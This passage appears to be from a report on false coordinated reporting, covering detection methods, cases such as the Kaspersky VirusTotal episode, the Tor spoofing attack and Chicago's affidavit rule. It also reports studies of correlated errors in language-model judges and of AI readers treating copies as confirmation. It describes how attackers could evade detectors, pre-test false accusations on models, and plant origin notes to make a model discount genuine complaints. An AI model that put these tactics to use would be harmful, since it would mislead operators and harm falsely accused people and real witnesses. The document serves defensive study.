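The tactic had been used before. Global Voices' *Vietnamese Government Opinion Shapers Target Activist Facebook Pages* (2014) described activists who suddenly lost access to their accounts for "abuse", although they had apparently broken no rules. A Facebook page had circulated instructions for reporting Viet Tan, a pro-democracy party. Meta (2022) later removed a network in Russia that had repeatedly reported people there and in Ukraine for invented violations.

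As Gleicher states it, Meta's rule against mass reporting covers people who work together to get an account or its content wrongly removed, so it applies to real accounts as well as fake ones. But an outsider may struggle to tell who is abusing whom. The Vietnamese government responded to the 2021 removal by saying the accounts belonged to "anti-state" elements. Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam’s government* called that claim false.

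### Accounts that act at the same time

A network that goes after many critics has to reuse its accounts or keep buying new ones, and reuse leaves a pattern. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, presented SynchroTrap, a system that Facebook used to find such patterns. It works as follows:

1. Record each action as a user, a time and an object, such as the page the user liked or the IP address the user logged in from.
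2. Match two users' actions if they involve the same object and fall within a set time of each other, such as an hour.
3. Calculate each pair's similarity over a longer period, such as a week. This is the number of matched actions divided by the total number of distinct actions, with each match counted once.
4. Link every pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold, and treat each connected group of accounts as a cluster.
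5. Discard small clusters. Facebook's security team set the minimum at 200 accounts, because almost every account in larger clusters proved malicious.

If two accounts each file ten reports in a week and eight of them match, their similarity is 8/(10 + 10 − 8), or 0.67.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's specialists inspected random samples and confirmed that over 99% of the accounts were malicious. Where Facebook already had other detectors, they had missed at least 70% of these accounts. Some accounts were well connected to ordinary users, so limits on trust links would probably have missed them too. However, SynchroTrap monitored likes, follows, app installations, photo uploads and logins, but not complaints. The inspection also did not measure how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed.

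Many of the accounts belonged to innocent people. Among those that Facebook reviewed for installing rogue apps, attackers had hijacked 43% with malware and 21% by tricking the owners. Facebook therefore cancelled only those actions of a flagged account that matched at least one action by every other account in the cluster, and it asked the account holders to pass a test such as a CAPTCHA.

An attacker can evade SynchroTrap by spreading his accounts' actions over more time or more objects. Cao and colleagues prove that the number of accounts he can use on one object is still limited. If the detection period contains w matching windows, the number of accounts must stay below the number of ways to choose half of them. With one-hour windows over a week, however, w is 168 and the limit is about 2 × 10⁴⁹. The true maximum may be far smaller, but finding it is an open mathematical problem.

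A false designation may need only a few accounts. Four accounts that report a target more than an hour apart never match. Even if all four report in the same minute, their cluster is far below the 200-account minimum.

### Unusually dense groups

Spreading reports out over time doesn't help against a method that ignores timing. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) searches for groups of accounts connected to the same objects unusually often, such as reviewers who all rate the same products. In a reporting system, the input would be a list of who reported whom.

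FRAUDAR gives a set S of reporters and targets the score

g(S) = f(S) / |S|

where |S| is the number of members and f(S) is the total weight of the reports among them. (An operator can also add weight for members that already look suspicious.) The algorithm starts with everyone in the set. It repeatedly removes the member whose removal leaves the highest score, until nobody is left, and returns the highest-scoring set it passed through. Hooi and colleagues prove that this set scores at least half as high as the best possible one.

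If each report has a weight of 1, 50 accounts that all report the same 20 targets score 14.3, which is 1,000 reports divided by 70 members (accounts plus targets). 1,000 honest reporters who file two reports each, spread over 500 targets, score 1.3. FRAUDAR instead gives each report a weight of 1/log(d + 5), where d is the number of reports on its target, because a popular target can attract many reports without fraud.

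The weight depends on the target's total, not the reporter's. This matters when an attacker uses *camouflage*, which is honest-looking activity that hides the fraud. Each of the 50 accounts could file 100 accurate reports about other targets and earn an excellent record under the accuracy-based weights described earlier. Those extra reports would not change the group's score in FRAUDAR.

To test FRAUDAR, Hooi and colleagues added 200 fake users and 200 fraudulent products to a sample of Amazon reviews. Its F1 score exceeded 0.95, with or without camouflage, once the fake users' reviews covered at least 4% of the possible user–product pairs. They also ran it on an existing dataset of 1.47 billion Twitter follower links from 2009. It found a group of 4,031 accounts that had made 68% of the possible follower links to another group of 4,313.

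The researchers checked samples of the followers and the followed accounts without knowing which accounts the algorithm had selected. They classed 57% of the followers and 40% of the followed accounts as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of a control group with similar follower counts. This result suggests that the algorithm found real fraud, but it would not be a good reason to punish every member of a dense group. Security companies that run the same monitoring software might also form a dense group, because they would keep reporting the same hostile machines.

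FRAUDAR has almost no power against an attack on one person. Fifty new accounts that report a single target score 50/51, or 0.98, before weighting. That is lower than the honest crowd's 1.3, so the algorithm would not single out those accounts.

### Copied mistakes

The content of reports can show that they are not independent, even when there are only a few. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) describes a way to detect websites that copy facts from one another. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because two accurate sources will often give the same correct answer but are much less likely to make the same mistake independently.

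The method compares the answers that two sources give to the same questions. Let ε be the chance that an independent answer is wrong, n the number of equally likely wrong answers, and c the share of a copier's answers that it takes from the other source. By Bayes' theorem, each comparison multiplies the odds that one source copies the other by a likelihood ratio. The table uses ε = 0.2 and c = 0.8.

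| Two reporters' answers | Multiplier for the odds of copying |
|---|---|
| Same correct answer | 1.2 |
| Same wrong answer, out of ten possible wrong answers | 40 |
| Same wrong answer, when only one is possible | 4.2 |
| Different answers | 0.2 |

If reporters can answer only "dangerous" or "harmless", there is one possible wrong answer, so any two reporters who are wrong about a case give the same answer. If the operator also asks what happened, where and at what time, a shared mistake becomes much stronger evidence of copying. However, detailed answers are more likely to identify a witness. An attacker can evade the test by making his accounts disagree about unimportant cases. Three disagreements multiply the odds that the accounts share a source by 0.008, which more than cancels the effect of one detailed shared mistake.

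Dong and colleagues cannot recognise mistakes without knowing the true answers, which they cannot find without knowing which sources copied. They therefore alternate between estimating the true answers and estimating who copied until the chosen answers stop changing. In the first round, they allow for a shared answer being either true or false. If they began by trusting the majority instead, a widely copied source's answers could be chosen before they had checked for copying.

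The method gives copied answers less weight instead of deleting them, because a copier may have checked some of them. Suppose three reporters agree, each pair has a 40% chance of being dependent, and a dependent reporter copies any given answer 80% of the time. The first report counts as 1, the second as 1 − 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.68, and the third as 0.68², or 0.46, for a total of 2.14. An exact calculation over every possible pattern of copying gives 2.08. The method's total is never below the exact one and exceeds it by at most 50%.

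This method would only partly help in the earlier example, where five Sybil accounts outvoted four honest reporters. Members of each group always agreed with one another, so the method might classify both groups as copiers. Each group would then count as about 1.25 reports, which would remove the Sybils' advantage but not show which group was right.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

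Community Notes doesn't need to identify copies. It uses a *bridging* method, which gives most credit to agreement between raters who usually disagree. X's published model predicts how rater u will rate note n:

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Ratings run from 0 (unhelpful) to 1 (helpful). The term μ is the overall average, and iᵤ measures how generous the rater is. The model learns the rater's viewpoint, fᵤ, and the note's slant, fₙ, from the pattern of ratings. The remaining term, iₙ, measures the note's appeal across viewpoints. X's published rules set a basic threshold of iₙ = 0.40 for showing a note.

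For example, let μ be 0.3, let every iᵤ be zero, and let half the raters have a viewpoint of +1 and the other half −1. If everyone rates a note helpful (1), a perfect fit has an iₙ of 0.7 and a slant of zero, so X shows the note. If one side rates it 1 and the other 0, iₙ is 0.2 and the slant is 0.5, so X doesn't show it. When only one side has rated a note, the fitting procedure attributes most of the support to slant, because it penalises large values of iₙ more heavily than large slants.

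An operator could ask raters whether an accusation is sound. A thousand accounts with one viewpoint would then mostly change the accusation's estimated slant. An attacker could defeat the method by having half of his accounts rate like one side and half like the other, and then having them all agree about the target. This takes time but no special access. A group on one side could also block a true accusation by rating it unhelpful.

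The paper on *Solidago*, a system for scoring online content (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024), mentions claims that disinformation groups have infiltrated Community Notes and are endangering it with coordinated attacks. The paper doesn't measure these attacks, so it is weak evidence of how often they succeed.

Bridging also makes some true accusations hard to establish. If a religious leader abuses members of his congregation, the people who saw it may all share one viewpoint, and outsiders have no direct knowledge of it. A lack of agreement across groups would then be weak evidence that the accusation is false.

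### AI swarms and the signals that remain

An *AI swarm* is a group of AI-run accounts that work towards one goal while keeping separate personas and adapting to the responses they receive. A swarm can word every complaint differently and give each account its own interests, writing style and active hours. Matching text and timing were useful signs of coordination partly because varying them by hand took effort, and language models remove most of that effort. Hooi and colleagues warned in 2016 that spammers could choose their wording to avoid detection.

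Human inspection has probably become less reliable too. *Social Turing Tests* (Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues, 2012) found that experienced reviewers could identify fake profiles on Facebook and Renren with almost no false alarms. But the study collected its Facebook fakes by searching for profile pictures that already appeared elsewhere on the web. An attacker can now generate a new face and a consistent life story for each account.

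Cao and colleagues suggested that malicious accounts act together partly because attackers have limited computing resources and have to meet their customers' deadlines. AI agents still need network connections, devices and accounts. In tests on a webmail service and four social networks, *EVILCOHORT* (2015) identified accounts controlled by botnets, which are networks of infected computers, even when the accounts posted nothing malicious. Meta likewise said in its *Q4 2024 Adversarial threat report* that its investigations of coordinated networks "focus on behavior, not content", and Meta (2026) still described deceptive behaviour and coordination as the basis for enforcement.

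These signals can also implicate innocent people. Cao and colleagues found that some IP addresses each served more than 100,000 Facebook users a day. A witness who uses Tor or a shared office connection may have the same IP address as an attacker.

The attacker can't hide the target, because every report has to name it. If he reuses the accounts against many victims, the operator can look for groups of accounts that repeatedly report the same targets. But if he uses four carefully separated accounts only once, their reports may look no different from those of four honest witnesses, and the operator then needs corroboration.

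### Real victims who report together

Suppose a fraudster sends a fake bank message to 300 people, and they all report him within an hour. If this is each person's only report that week, SynchroTrap's calculation gives every pair of victims a similarity of 1. The group is also larger than Facebook's 200-account minimum, so a system that applied the same rule to complaints would flag the victims' reports as an attack.

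The victims' reports came together because the fraud was real. Once the truth about the sender is fixed, one victim's chance of being mistaken may have little to do with another's. The r in the formula measures that dependence between errors, and similar timing is a poor substitute for it. (A later section covers honest observers who make the same error.)

Deleting the cluster would discard the strongest evidence against the fraudster. Discounting the reports instead keeps some of that evidence, but how much depends on the size of the discount. In the running example, four independent victims produce a 94% probability of danger. With Dong and colleagues' discount, at the dependence probabilities used above, their reports count as about 2.5, and the probability falls to roughly 14%. If the operator wrongly sets r at 0.5, the reports can never count as more than two, however many victims there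 are, and the probability stays below 4%.

Discounting therefore solves only part of the problem. The operator should estimate r from past cases whose truth it has established, and compare groups that reported real events with groups that lied. It can also check whether the reports contain different details that fit together. A false story can have varied details too, so bank records or server logs that the reporters could not alter would be better evidence.

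### Fakes that discredit genuine reports

A target can exploit these detectors by accusing himself. A fraudster, for example, knows roughly when his victims will notice the theft. If four of them report him, he can have 197 obviously fake accounts make the same accusation in the same hour, bringing the total to 201, just over Facebook's minimum cluster size. At an average of ten cents per X or Instagram verification code, the fakes would cost about $20.

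The table compares ways of handling the reports when the victims are independent, the fakes are copies of one another, and each independent report has a likelihood ratio of 20. Four reports alone are too few to form a cluster, so the operator would delete or merge them only after the fakes arrive.

| Rule | Probability of danger from four victims | Probability after adding 197 fakes |
|---|---|---|
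| Delete everything in the cluster | 94% | 0.01% |
| Treat the whole cluster as one report | 94% | 0.2% |
| Apply the formula with the average correlation of all reports | 94% | 0.2% |
| Group the copies, then count each victim and the group of fakes once | 94% | 99.7% |

The averaged formula fails badly here because adding an accusation should never reduce the weight of the accusations already there. The fakes raise the average correlation so much that all 201 reports together count as only 1.04 independent reports, although the four victims' evidence has not changed. Discounting answers this attack only if the operator applies it among the copies and leaves the independent reports at full weight.

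Detecting reports that come from one source is harder if the fakes imitate the victims' reports. Dong and colleagues try to infer who copied whom using a single snapshot of the data, but an operator also knows when each report arrived. It can give full weight to an early report and discount later ones that repeat its details. However, a fraudster who files his fakes first could still make the victims look like copiers. In the worst case, the operator merges all 201 reports into one, which still preserves more evidence than deleting them.

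Hoang and colleagues limit untrusted influence without deciding which accounts belong to a cluster. On Tournesol, a platform where people compare videos, the extra voting weight given to insufficiently trusted users can't exceed two votes plus a tenth of the trusted users' combined weight. If an operator applied this cap to accusations, reports from four unknown victims could count as two. Adding 197 fake reports from unknown accounts would leave the total at two, so the fraudster would gain nothing. But 197 fake reports with no victims' reports among them would also count as two.

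## When honest reporters and AI readers share the same error

Honest reporters can agree on a false accusation because they copied one another or saw the same forged evidence. Antivirus companies ran into both problems between 2009 and 2013.

### Ten harmless files

VirusTotal is a website that runs uploaded files through many companies' virus scanners and shares the results with those companies. In January 2010, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky publicised an experiment in which its staff created 20 harmless files and set its own scanner to flag ten of them as malicious. They then re-uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal over several days. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging the ten files, according to *On the way to better testing*, a post on Kaspersky's research blog, Securelist.

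The other ten files served as a control, because scanners that judged each file on its contents should have treated both groups alike. Securelist gives no result for them. A reader's comment on *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a forum post in which Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, wrote that nobody flagged the unlabelled files. This is weak evidence. The company conceded that over-sensitive scanners, rather than copying, probably caused some of the false alarms.

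A German computer magazine had already tried the same thing with one file. Kaspersky flagged it at the magazine's request, and some months later more than 20 scanners on VirusTotal also flagged it.

Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, ran a similar test without flagging the files itself. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified clean files and said they were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged them almost at once, and a week later half did. The first seven did not copy the error from Dr.Web, but some of the later ones probably copied it from those seven. Sharov was recalling a test from more than three years earlier.

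The companies had a commercial reason to copy. Magazines compared scanners on hundreds of thousands of files. The testers could not examine them all, so they often classed a file as malicious because several scanners flagged it. A scanner that correctly passed a clean file could then lose marks. In Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, researchers from Kaspersky and its rival ESET agreed that this biased the comparisons.

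If each company's verdict had the likelihood ratio of 20 used earlier, 15 independent verdicts would raise the odds of danger from 1 in 10,000 to about three quadrillion to one. But Kaspersky had made up the first label, so the other 14 companies' agreement added no evidence of danger.

### Doctored files and the accusation against Kaspersky

An attacker also planted evidence by inserting malicious code into a legitimate program and sending the altered copy to VirusTotal. A scanner that flagged the copy was right, because it did contain malicious code. But the scanner later wrongly blocked the genuine program too, because it closely resembled the altered copy.

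In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, Kaspersky (2015) says this happened to his own company. In November 2012 its products blocked the games platform Steam, Mail.ru's game centre and the messaging program QQ. In the months before, its laboratory had received several dozen altered copies of these programs, with malicious code placed exactly where automated systems would look for it. The false alarms began when the real publishers released updates.

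Microsoft had a similar problem in March 2013, when its antivirus program quarantined customers' printer software. Dennis Batchelder, who ran its antimalware research, told Reuters he needed about six hours to find the cause. His team later found hundreds, then thousands, of altered files. Avast found doctored network drivers, and a former AVG executive described waves of bad samples about four times a year for four years. These accounts leave little doubt that the attacks took place. Antivirus companies met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss them, but did not establish who was responsible.

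In August 2015 Reuters reported that two anonymous former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of secretly sabotaging rivals on and off for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013. They said Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish companies he thought were copying his software, and that researchers had spent weeks or months at a time working out how to fool rivals' scanners.

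Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusation false and said its 2010 experiment was a single public test with files nobody used. When Reuters followed up with emails from anonymous sources, Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied that they might not be genuine. Reuters had no evidence connecting the company to the printer incident, and the allegation remains unproven.

Sharov argued that a company that analyses every file itself would never be fooled by tests like his and Kaspersky's. Such analysis probably does protect against copied labels, but it would not have been enough against the doctored files, which Kaspersky's own laboratory evaluated and classed as malicious.

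### Forged traffic from Tor relays

In the October 2024 attack on Tor, described in the first section, each forged connection request was a single packet sent to port 22, which administrators use to log in to machines remotely. The forged sender addresses belonged to Tor relays and to the directory authorities, the servers that maintain the list of relays.

Osservatorio Nessuno's *Censorship attack against the Tor network* (2024) reports that the attacker targeted honeypots and networks with intrusion detectors that send complaints, sometimes automatically. The attacker therefore chose who would complain. Complaints began on 20 October and reached large hosting companies such as OVH and Hetzner. gus criticises a single security company for refusing to investigate and attributes much of the reporting to it, so there were fewer reporters than complaints.

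Pierre Bourdon, a relay operator who corresponded with that company, wrote that it looked up the senders' addresses on VirusTotal and cited the results as proof of infection. If those results came from earlier complaints or from the same forged traffic, they repeated the original error and were not independent evidence.

CyberInsider's *Tor relays targeted in IP spoofing campaign causing widespread disruptions* describes relays that received replies to packets they had never sent. This evidence of their innocence was at their end of the connection, not the reporters'. Osservatorio Nessuno says the complaints listed failed login attempts, but a sender with a forged address normally can't complete the opening handshake, let alone try a password. Either some complaints described more than the monitors had detected, or some of the traffic was not forged.

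Hosting companies receive too many automated complaints to investigate them all. Corallo (2024), replying to Bourdon on a mailing list for network operators, said he discards complaints from any network that doesn't answer requests for more information. He found that this removed the false complaints. The rule would also discard a true report from an anonymous witness who left no way to reply.

### Why the earlier defences accept these reports

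The antivirus companies and the owners of the network monitors were real organisations, so an identity check would have accepted them. A monitor that had correctly reported hundreds of hostile scans would have had a high reputation. Its owner would also have been willing to post a bond, expecting the report to be right.

Copying detection could have caught the antivirus companies that repeated Kaspersky's labels. It would have been much less useful for the Tor complaints, because monitors on different networks recorded the forged packets separately. An operator who estimated the correlation between the monitors' errors from past cases might have found almost none, since nobody had fooled them all at once before.

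The probability rule shows how much damage a rare shared error can do. Let f be the chance that a harmless target suffers an error that makes every observer report it. The reports then have a probability of at least f if the target is harmless, and of at most 1 if it is dangerous. Their combined likelihood ratio therefore has a ceiling:

LR ≤ 1/f

If 1 target in 10,000 is dangerous and f is 1 in 100,000, the probability of danger can't exceed 91%, however many observers report. If f is 1 in 1,000, it can't exceed 9%. The effect is even larger when there are few reports. In the running example, four reports give a probability of 94% if their errors are independent, but only 1.6% if f is 1 in 100,000. The operator can't just take f from past records, because an attacker who forges evidence raises f for the target he has chosen.

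### Language models that make the same mistakes

Asking several AI models to check an accusation helps an operator only if the models make different mistakes, so that one can notice what another missed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

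When the only possible answers are "dangerous" and "harmless", the important measure is how often two models are wrong about the same cases. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

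The nine models counted as 2.2 independent reports under the formula for the effective number of reports. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99%. Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. More sophisticated voting methods, including Dawid-Skene, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

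Newer models don't appear to solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of chatbot answers, asking which answer was better. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges.

Suppose three models each misclassify 8% of harmless targets as dangerous. If their errors were independent, all three would make the same mistake on about 0.05% of harmless targets, or five in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.56, they would do so on between 1.5% and 4.8%, or 150 to 480 in 10,000. Judging accusations is a different task from judging chatbot answers, so the correlation for accusations could be higher or lower.

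A more varied panel helps somewhat. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three-model panel's 93.3%. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did best. The researchers warn that a small group of judges with the same weakness can make the majority less reliable even as the average correlation falls. They recommend testing a panel on trusted examples before choosing how to combine its votes.

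An attacker can also tailor a false report to the models that will read it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a model adopts a wrong answer from an outside source more often if it already considered that answer plausible. Someone planning a false accusation could try several versions on public models and submit the one that most of them accept.

### How AI readers treat repeated reports

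An AI model may also read the reports and decide whether they are credible. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested whether such a model mistakes copies of a claim for confirmation of it. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, attributed them to invented news outlets and asked four models whether each claim was true. The models knew nothing about these people, much as an AI reader would know little about a private person accused in a report. The table shows how many of the false claims each model accepted.

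| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies with a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so they were responding to the presentation rather than the truth. Adding copies did not always raise acceptance, which fell to 44% for Llama and 50% for phi4 with ten copies. The number of outlets also mattered, since Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from the same outlet.

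Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that reliably discounted the copies when told about their origin. It was also significantly more likely to accept three differently worded reports than three identical ones, although different wording doesn't prove that the reports came from separate investigations.

In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) collected 336,000 statement ratings from four models that read simulated social media feeds. Repetition made Gemma-3-4b rate statements as more truthful, but it had no such effect on GPT-5-nano, which was mildly sceptical of repeated content. All four models date from 2025 or earlier.

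In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting information. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that preference. Schuster's proposed correction reduced this repetition bias by up to 79.2%. In a reporting system, a repeated accusation might outweigh an official record that clears the target.

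### Tracing reports to their origin

These cases suggest that an operator should trace each report to the observation behind it and count observations instead of reports. In Kaspersky's experiment, every copied verdict would have led back to one label that was not based on any observation.

Metales and colleagues tested an automated version. They inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles, grouped the articles that seemed to repeat one another, and showed the AI reader only one report from each group. The grouping reduced phi4's acceptance of false claims from 57–67% to 9% when the attacker used plain copies, 14% when the attacker reworded them, and 34% when the attacker also added invented details. It also reduced acceptance of true claims, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama.

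When three language models each rewrote 200 articles, text matching linked none of the new versions to the originals. A second test, added to catch such copies, counts the people, places and organisations in a later report that an earlier one doesn't mention, since a separate investigation usually turns up new names. This test recognised most of the AI rewrites but only 17% of the ordinary news articles that drew on a shared source. Neither test can detect people who agree on a lie and then write their own accounts.

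Even a correct trace doesn't tell the operator how much to discount. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) studied artificial cases in which two sources each produced three reports, and each report was right 65% of the time. They calculated what three agreeing reports from one source are worth:

| Correlation between the reports' errors | Worth in independent reports |
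|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.0 |

Counting all reports from one source as a single report is exact only when those reports always share their errors. Three employees of one company may have seen different things, and merging their reports would discard what two of them saw.

Shao and colleagues also told language models to count each source once. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and this moved their estimates further from the correct probability. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction did harm when the correlation between errors was 0 and helped when it was 1. Shao and colleagues recommend comparing each model's answers with and without the instruction on cases where the truth is known.

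The information about origin may itself be false. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the claims when given one report, but none when given three copies and a note saying they came from one source. The same kind of note cut its acceptance of claims backed by differently worded reports from 100% to 36%. The model couldn't check any of these notes, so a guilty target could exploit this by telling the operator that the genuine complaints against him are all rewrites of one story. A false note saying that copies were independent made no significant difference to any of the four models.

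The trace also has to go back far enough. Each Tor complaint led to a genuine log entry on a real machine, and an operator who stopped there would have counted it as an observation. Finding the packets' true source required help from two outside organisations, InterSecLab and GreyNoise, and the source was not shut down until 7 November, 18 days after the first complaints. Some relay operators still could not access their hosting accounts a day later. If the original observer is a person, tracing a report to its origin may also reveal who they are.

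## What the filters cost genuine whistleblowers

Tracing a report to its origin is most dangerous when the origin is an insider. Suppose an accountant discovers that her employer bills customers for safety tests it never ran. She will probably file one report in her life. She has no record as a reporter, knows nobody else who reports, can't pay a deposit without leaving a trace, and would lose her job if her employer learned her name. Four of the defences described so far work against her:

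- An identity check makes her show a document or a phone number to a company that her employer could sue or a hacker could break into. If she refuses, the operator ignores her report or gives it less weight.
- A reputation system gives her first report no weight, and she will never file a second.
- A bond costs her money if the judge can't confirm what she saw.
- If a colleague who saw the same invoices reports in the same week, a correlation detector may treat the two reports as copies, and the details that would show otherwise could identify her.

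If each filter put off or excluded 30% of honest insiders, independently of the others, only 24% would get through all four. In practice, several filters would probably stop the same people, so fewer would be lost overall, but most of them would be people like the accountant.

Operators can rarely measure this loss, because they never see the reports that people decide not to file. Chicago is an exception because its complaint system had two steps for years, and the city kept records of people who took only the first.

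### The journey to Chicago's complaint office

From 2004, Illinois law required anyone who complained about a police officer to swear in an affidavit that the complaint was true. *Going the Extra Mile* (Ba, 2020) examines the burden this placed on complainants. They could start a complaint by phone, post or online, but from the end of 2010 they had to sign the affidavit in person at the complaint office. The office closed cases that had no signed affidavit.

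In December 2011 the office moved from the South Side to the Near West Side. The journey became longer for some residents and shorter for others, for reasons unrelated to their complaints. Ba compared how often people signed before and after the move within the same police beat, the small area that one patrol covers. This difference-in-differences design controls for any permanent differences between neighbourhoods. The data include 6,763 civilian complaints about incidents between January 2011 and July 2014. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

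| Type of complaint | Share signed | Relative fall in signing for each extra 3.6 miles | Signatures lost per 1,000 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46% | 8.6% | 40 |
| Serious (such as force, searches and arrests) | 52% | 6.2% | 32 |
| Police failed to provide a service | 31% | 16.3% | 51 |
| The same, Black complainants only | 25% | 40.3% | 101 |

When Ba reran the analysis with an invented move in May 2011, the effect was small and not statistically significant, which supports the result. The main weakness is that Ba had no home addresses and had to measure distance from the incident instead.

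These estimates measure the effect of inconvenience but not of fear. The office was a 21-minute drive away on average, yet more than half of complainants never signed, so distance explains only a small part of the loss. The other complainants who didn't sign may have been afraid to put their names to a complaint, unable to take a weekday off, or aware that their case was weak.

The affidavit requirement did screen out some weak complaints. In Black neighbourhoods, investigators upheld complaints more often when the incident had happened farther from the office, as one would expect if people travelled a long way only with a strong case. When Ba simulated removing the requirement, investigations of serious complaints rose by 5.1% and investigations of failures to provide a service by 37.6%, but the share of serious allegations that investigators upheld fell by 9.8%.

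However, complainants' willingness to give up time was a poor guide to which complaints would succeed. Ba estimated that Black complainants would give up about twice as much time as others to complete a complaint. Yet investigators upheld only 2.7% of their allegations of constitutional violations, compared with 11.1% for Hispanic complainants and 30.4% for white ones. Persistence may be a poor sign of truth, or the investigators may have been biased. In either case, an automated system trained on these records would make mistakes.

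### What Chicago closed without investigating

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Use of the Affidavit Override in Disciplinary Investigations* (2020) examined cases that began in 2017 and 2018. Of 3,678 finalised investigations, the agencies closed 2,290, or 62.3%, because nobody had signed an affidavit. The Chicago Tribune had earlier reported a figure of 58% for complaints filed from 2011 to 2014. The US Justice Department called the affidavit requirement a "tremendous disincentive to come forward with legitimate claims".

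Lawsuits give some idea of how many of these complaints had merit. The Justice Department found that in most cases where the city paid a victim of police misconduct a large settlement or verdict, the complaint office had closed its own investigation of the same events for lack of an affidavit. The rule therefore discarded complaints serious enough to cost the city a lot of money. These people may have had reasons other than fear for not signing an affidavit, since lawyers often tell clients not to give statements during a lawsuit.

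In one case, a woman called 911 to say that her fiancé, a police officer, had injured her. The sergeant who responded opened a complaint. More than a year later, two investigators visited her home and told her 12-year-old son that she should contact them "regarding her complaint", although she had never filed one. She did not reply, and the agency closed the case for lack of an affidavit. An operator can endanger a reporter who fears someone in her household just by trying to contact her.

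In Chicago, if video, medical records, GPS data or other "objective, verifiable evidence" supported an allegation, the head of one investigating agency could authorise the other to proceed without a sworn affidavit. The agencies requested this only 98 times between February 2005 and December 2018. Investigators upheld allegations in these cases more often than in cases with a signed affidavit. That is partly because a case needed good evidence to qualify, but it also means that such evidence could substitute for a signed affidavit.

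The alternative failed mainly because investigators didn't look for the evidence. The Chicago Office of Inspector General reviewed 183 cases closed for lack of an affidavit and judged the preliminary investigation inadequate in 21.3% of them. In 26 cases, a witness or another person who had complained on the victim's behalf was listed in the file and could have signed an affidavit. Investigators recorded giving them the chance in only seven of those cases.

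### Illinois drops the affidavit

Illinois abolished the requirement in 2021. Under the current statute, *50 ILCS 725/3.8*, a person who complains about a police officer does not have to provide a sworn affidavit "or any other legal documentation". According to the Civic Federation's *Summary of Provisions in Illinois House Bill 3653*, the same reform ended the rule that officers must learn the complainant's name before an administrative proceeding.

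The change took effect slowly. The ACLU of Illinois (2022), a civil liberties group, noted that it applied only to union contracts signed after 1 July 2021, and that the contracts covering Chicago's police supervisors ran until June 2022. The Chicago Police Department now tells the public in a brochure that an affidavit is no longer needed. But CheckCU, a local watchdog site, found more than a year after the change that the city of Evanston still required a name and home address on its form. The city said on its website that it would not treat a submission without valid contact details as a complaint.

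Police officers who report colleagues are closer to the accountant's position, and for them the matter was still unsettled in 2026. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Recommendation to Inform and Improve Future Investigations Regarding Duty to Report* (2026) proposed adding an anonymous portal to the police order on reporting misconduct. The police department answered that an anonymous report doesn't release officers from the duties they have beyond the first report. An officer who uses a portal might therefore still have to come forward to comply with the order.

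### Anonymous reports on company hotlines

Many companies already accept anonymous reports from employees. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 users of its hotline and case-management software received in 2025. At the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous. Safecall (2026), another hotline operator, found that 56% of all its cases were anonymous.

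A median gives a small firm the same weight as a huge one. NAVEX also publishes the share of anonymous reports for each type of allegation, and these figures imply that only about 28% of all reports were anonymous. This is lower than the median because the organisations with the most reports receive a smaller share of them anonymously. Even at 28%, refusing anonymous reports would remove hundreds of thousands of reports from this dataset, unless the reporters agreed to give their names.

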